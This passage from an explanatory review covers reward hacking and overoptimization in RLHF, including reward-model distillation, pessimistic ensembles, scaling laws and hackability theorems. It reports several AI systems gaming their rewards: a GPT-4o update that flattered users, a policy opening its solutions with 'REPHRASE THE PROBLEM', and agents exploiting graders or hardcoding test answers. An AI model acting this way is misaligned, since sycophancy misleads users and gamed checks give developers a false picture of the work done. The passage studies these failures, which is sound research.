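The paper proves that, if the pairs cover every possible response, this distillation leads to the same policy as RLHF with the same reward model. Distillation therefore removes a fault of DPO but keeps the reward model's faults. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write a careful answer and a flattering one, whose true rewards are 2 and 1. A faulty reward model gives them 1 and 3. With β = 1, the distilled policy has zero loss when it writes the flattering answer about 7.4 times as often as the careful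 one. With the true rewards, it would write the careful answer about 2.7 times as often as the flattering one.

Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that a poor reward model can still produce a degenerate policy. Their remedy is a pessimistic version, which uses a set of plausible reward models and looks for the policy that does best in the worst case. It maximises

the smallest, over reward models i in the set, of (the policy's average reward from i − the reference policy's average reward from i) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

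In practice, they minimise the distillation loss for whichever reward model the policy matches best, plus a weighted KL(reference policy ‖ policy). This is less optimistic than it may sound, because the KL term favours reward models that require little change from the reference policy. The term also runs in the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty. It averages over the reference policy's responses, so it rises steeply when the policy almost stops producing a response that the reference policy often produces, as can happen under DPO.

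### The length-bias experiment

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on Reddit summaries, using deliberately biased data. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons, then used it to relabel all the pairs and evaluate the trained policies. The oracle preferred the longer summary 61% of the time. They then drew training sets of 30,000 relabelled pairs, in which the longer summary won 20% to 80% of the time, depending on the set.

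When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distilled policies beat both DPO and IPO, an earlier attempt to make DPO more robust. The pessimistic version with an ensemble of five reward models was generally the best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. Adding pessimism to DPO without distillation did not improve on the distilled methods.

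Fisch and colleagues designed the ensemble around length, training its members on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. When the policy's training data favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched the members that had learned to favour long ones, so the ensemble supplied a correction that the policy's data lacked. The team also tried an ensemble of checkpoints, copies of one reward model saved at different points in its training, and saw no gain.

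As in the gold-model experiment by Coste and colleagues, the same model labelled the data and scored the results. The experiment therefore measures how well a policy recovers the oracle's preferences, including its preference for longer summaries, from skewed data. It doesn't show that distillation would stop summaries from growing too long.

Without a planted bias, the gains were modest. On a dialogue dataset, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, the pessimistic ensemble's policy beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO's policy. Directly against DPO's policy, the ensemble's won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%. The policy distilled from a single reward model won and lost equally often against DPO's.

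The pessimistic method depends on which reward models are in the set. Fisch and colleagues point out that a small set may not include any good approximation of what people want, while in a very rich set, some member will score almost any change to the policy badly. If one reward model scores A one unit above B and another scores B one unit above A, the safest policy is the reference policy itself. They recommend the smallest set that contains a reasonable reward model. For length, they knew what to vary, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not notice that news summaries were losing their numbers until they saw the output of policies they had already trained.

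## Would a perfect fit to human ratings end reward hacking?

Ensembles, transformed rewards and distillation all take the raters' judgments as the standard. Suppose a reward model met that standard exactly and predicted how raters would judge every response a policy could write. It could still reward the wrong thing, because raters sometimes prefer a response that doesn't serve the developers' goal. The error in a reward is the sum of two gaps:

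reward − goal = (reward − ratings) + (ratings − goal)

A perfect fit would close only the first gap. How much reward hacking remained would depend on the size of the second gap and how far a policy could exploit it.

### Bad predictions or a bad measure?

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the hacks that their ensembles failed to prevent to prediction errors that the reward models share. Lists are the best evidence for this, since a reward model that predicted the raters correctly would have given the policy little reward for writing so many. A perfect predictor would also give lower scores to summaries long enough to make raters lose patience.

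Nathan Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from the course that accompanies the RLHF Book, argues that overoptimization is a problem of measurement, not generalization. A model that overfits does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy improves at what the reward model measures, even on held-out prompts, but that measure no longer matches what users want.

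His main example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model endorsed almost anything users told it. When one user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards during training. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and users in A/B tests preferred it to the old one. Only expert testers reported that it "felt off".

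The A/B tests make this a strong case for Lambert's view. People were judging the new model's answers, so a perfect predictor of their approval would presumably have scored the update higher too. But OpenAI was combining several rewards, and it might have prevented the problem by giving less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without changing how it collected ratings.

Anca Dragan made a more general point in *What to optimize for*, an invited talk at the ICML machine learning conference in July 2025. She called what to optimize a "deeper and harder question" than how to optimize it. Her abstract covers robot arms, self-driving cars and Google's Gemini, but not reward hacking or human ratings. Her point is a reason to examine the objective first, but not evidence of how far ratings differ from the goal.

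Lambert's distinction is too sharp. One of his examples of gaming is a policy that repeats rare tokens because they trigger a quirk of the reward model. Raters would be unlikely to choose such text, so the reward model's high score for it is a prediction error. Conversely, the ensemble experiments include a case that fits his diagnosis, in which news summaries became vaguer when rewarded only for factual consistency.

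New human ratings could often distinguish the two problems. If raters reject the responses that the reward model scores highly, the model has predicted their ratings badly. If they approve of the responses, but the responses still fail by a better standard, the ratings are the problem. Without such ratings, either problem could explain the longer Reddit summaries in the ensemble experiments.

### Goodhart's law and the overoptimization curve

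Both diagnoses are versions of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a university's rejection rate may indicate how good applicants think it is, until the university starts rejecting strong applicants to raise the rate.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens with reward models. Like Coste and colleagues after them, they used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters, in this case one with 6 billion parameters. They optimized policies against smaller reward models trained on its labels and tracked the gold score. For best-of-n, its change from the starting policy followed

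R = d(a − b·d), where d = √KL

Here a is the initial rate of improvement and b is how quickly the improvement wears off. The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, and the usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n, the curve gives these values:

| Samples (n) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
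| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Sampling 1,000 responses instead of 150 reduces the gain only slightly in this example, but at d = 4 the whole gain is gone. That last row is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions only up to n = 60,000.

Where reward hacking begins on this curve depends on the definition. If it means overoptimization, it begins at d = 2. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as ending up with less true reward than the base policy, which happens only beyond d = 4.

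Why does the true reward fall at all? Suppose each reward is quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Choosing responses with higher rewards then always raises their expected quality, by a fixed share of the rise in reward:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the variances are equal, half the apparent improvement is real. Such noise slows progress but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the reward model's failures on responses unlike its training data. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gains diminished more slowly.

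This is evidence that better prediction helps. Lambert presents the same curve as the formal version of his argument, but it fits his diagnosis poorly. The gold model produced the labels and defined true quality, so the ratings matched the goal by design. A reward model that matched the gold model perfectly would have shown no decline. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between labels and what people want is a second source of overoptimization, which their experiment leaves out.

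In reinforcement learning the curve has a similar shape, R = d(a − b·log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, so dropping the reward model doesn't remove the problem. The study used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

### How much would a closer fit help?

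More ratings bring a reward model closer to the raters, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If log M is the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 25%. If K is already larger than log M, letting the policy move further adds nothing.

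They proved this for a simplified model in which the quality of each response is an independent random draw. In that model, comparing two responses gives no information about a third, whereas real reward models do generalize. The formula still closely fitted the results of their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They again treated that model as the truth, so these results also concern only the gap between reward and ratings.

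Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived an exact expression for the true reward that a policy loses when it optimizes an imperfect reward model. The loss depends on e^(error/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty, so a weaker penalty greatly magnifies the effect of the same error. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write two answers with true rewards of 1 and 0, and the reward model overrates the worse one by 2. Compared with training on the true reward, the policy loses 0.05 when β = 10, 0.46 when β = 1, and almost 1.00 when β = 0.1.

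They also proved that averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the policy's true reward and the ideal in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the reward models are right on average, so that their errors cancel. The hacks that survived ensembling probably break this assumption, and the authors leave systematic bias to future work.

They also point out that a reward model can fit human comparisons perfectly, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, and still be wrong by any amount, because a comparison records which response won but not by how much. An error in the zero point is harmless, but if the reward model exaggerates the gap between two responses, the policy will favour the winner too strongly even when the order is right. They suggest collecting information about the strength of preferences. That could bring rewards closer to what raters think, but it wouldn't correct for raters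 who strongly prefer flattery.

### A hackable reward need not be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a policy can safely optimize an imperfect reward, or proxy. It calls two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. Moving from one of these policies to the other then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

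Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and at least two actions, where every state is reachable and reward depends only on the current state and action. If the set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set are equivalent on it, meaning that they order all its policies identically. A reward function is non-trivial if it doesn't give every policy the same value. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and all sufficiently small changes to that policy's action probabilities.

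A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function has a fixed direction in which value rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in behaviour raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. An open set of policies always allows such a change, because any small enough change to a policy in the set stays within it.

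The condition is so strict that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still fail it. Suppose three responses to a prompt have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a reward model gives them 2, 1.5 and 0. A policy that writes the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both scales. A policy that always writes the middle response gets 1.5 from the reward model but a true reward of only 1, so the two reward functions are hackable.

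Yet optimizing this reward model fully would produce a policy that always writes the best response. With a KL penalty of β = 1 and a reference policy that writes the three responses equally often, training would raise the average true reward from 1.00 to about 1.50, compared with 1.58 for training on the true reward. The theorem proves that the set contains a harmful change, but not that training will make that change or that the harm will be large.

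Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts cases that hardly matter in practice, such as a dishwashing robot that could score badly at washing dishes while solving climate change. They did find that safe proxies exist when the set of policies is finite, since every reward function then has a partner that is unhackable and non-trivial but not equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to that result: the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line.

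The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but a KL penalty or an ensemble can still reduce the expected damage while the reward stays hackable in this sense. The theorem also implies that, trivial rewards aside, a reward that fit human ratings perfectly would be unhackable over such a set of policies only if the ratings ranked all the policies in the same order as the true goal does. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and recommend validating a trained policy before deploying it.

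### Do checkable rewards escape the problem?

For some tasks, a program can replace the rater. It can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run tests on code. This removes the need to predict human preferences, but what the program checks may still differ from the goal.

Berant has co-written two papers that use rewards of this kind, though neither presents its method as a remedy for reward hacking. In the first, *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues wanted to make training on maths problems more efficient. A check on the final answer gives no credit for a good step in a failed solution, so they added a reward for each step. This reward equals the change in the chance that a second policy, called the prover, would go on to reach the correct answer. If a step raises that chance from 30% to 50%, it earns 0.2.

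The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong, since one that almost always fails or almost always succeeds is no help in distinguishing good steps from bad ones. The team trained verifiers to predict the step rewards and used them with Google's Gemma models. Compared with training on final answers alone, this raised accuracy by more than 6% and made training five to six times as sample-efficient.

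An alternative version of the step reward failed in a way that closely resembles reward hacking. It rewarded the prover's chance of success after each step, instead of the change in that chance, and the policy learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Restating a problem achieves nothing, but if the prover can solve that problem 80% of the time, restating it earns 0.8 under this version and zero when the reward is for the change. In one example, the policy rephrased a question about choosing 4 people from 25, wrote down the right formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. The check on final answers was sound, but the extra reward was easier to pursue than a correct answer.

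In the second paper, *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues trained a model when to search for information and when to express uncertainty. Berant was the last author and one of four core contributors. Three copies of a Gemma model worked together on factual questions. One received the question and queried two helpers, one that could search Wikipedia and one that could search medical abstracts. Each helper could search or rely on memory, then mark its reply as an answer or a hedge. The group received a reward for the accuracy of the final answer, minus a small penalty for each search.

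Before training, the model ran a search on at least 97% of questions. After training, when working alone, it did so on 10% to 48%, depending on the tool and the dataset. Accuracy often improved or held steady, but the Wikipedia agent's score fell from 0.52 to 0.43 on one set of questions about obscure subjects. The model also became better at hedging when it was likely to be wrong.

That honesty depended on the incentives. When the team told the first agent which helper had which search tool, that agent could choose between replies without relying on their stated confidence, and the model's hedges became much less informative. Training rewarded correct answers, so the model learned to report its confidence well only when doing so helped the group find them. The method also needs known answers, and the team hopes to extend it to tasks without them.

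Developers have new reasons to doubt their checks as models become more capable. Lambert reports that in large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, models now exploit graders, tools and the software that runs the tests instead of solving the task. Agents took similar shortcuts in *BAITBENCH*. For example, if a test suite checks a sorting program on three lists, a program that only stores the sorted versions of those lists will pass. The test suite is the reward model in this case, and the program passes without any prediction error in the reward model.

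Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curve might not hold for models that can actively manipulate their rewards, which the models they studied were too weak to do. Their estimates of how far a policy can safely be optimized may therefore not apply to agents that can inspect or alter a grader.

Once developers can reliably recognize a hack, they can stop rewarding it. Setlur and colleagues removed the reward for rephrasing by changing the formula, and a few known answers prevented the late collapse that Rentschler and Roberts had seen. Training against an unreliable detector is riskier. If developers penalize only the hacks it catches, the ones it misses become the easiest way to earn reward, and further training may favour them.
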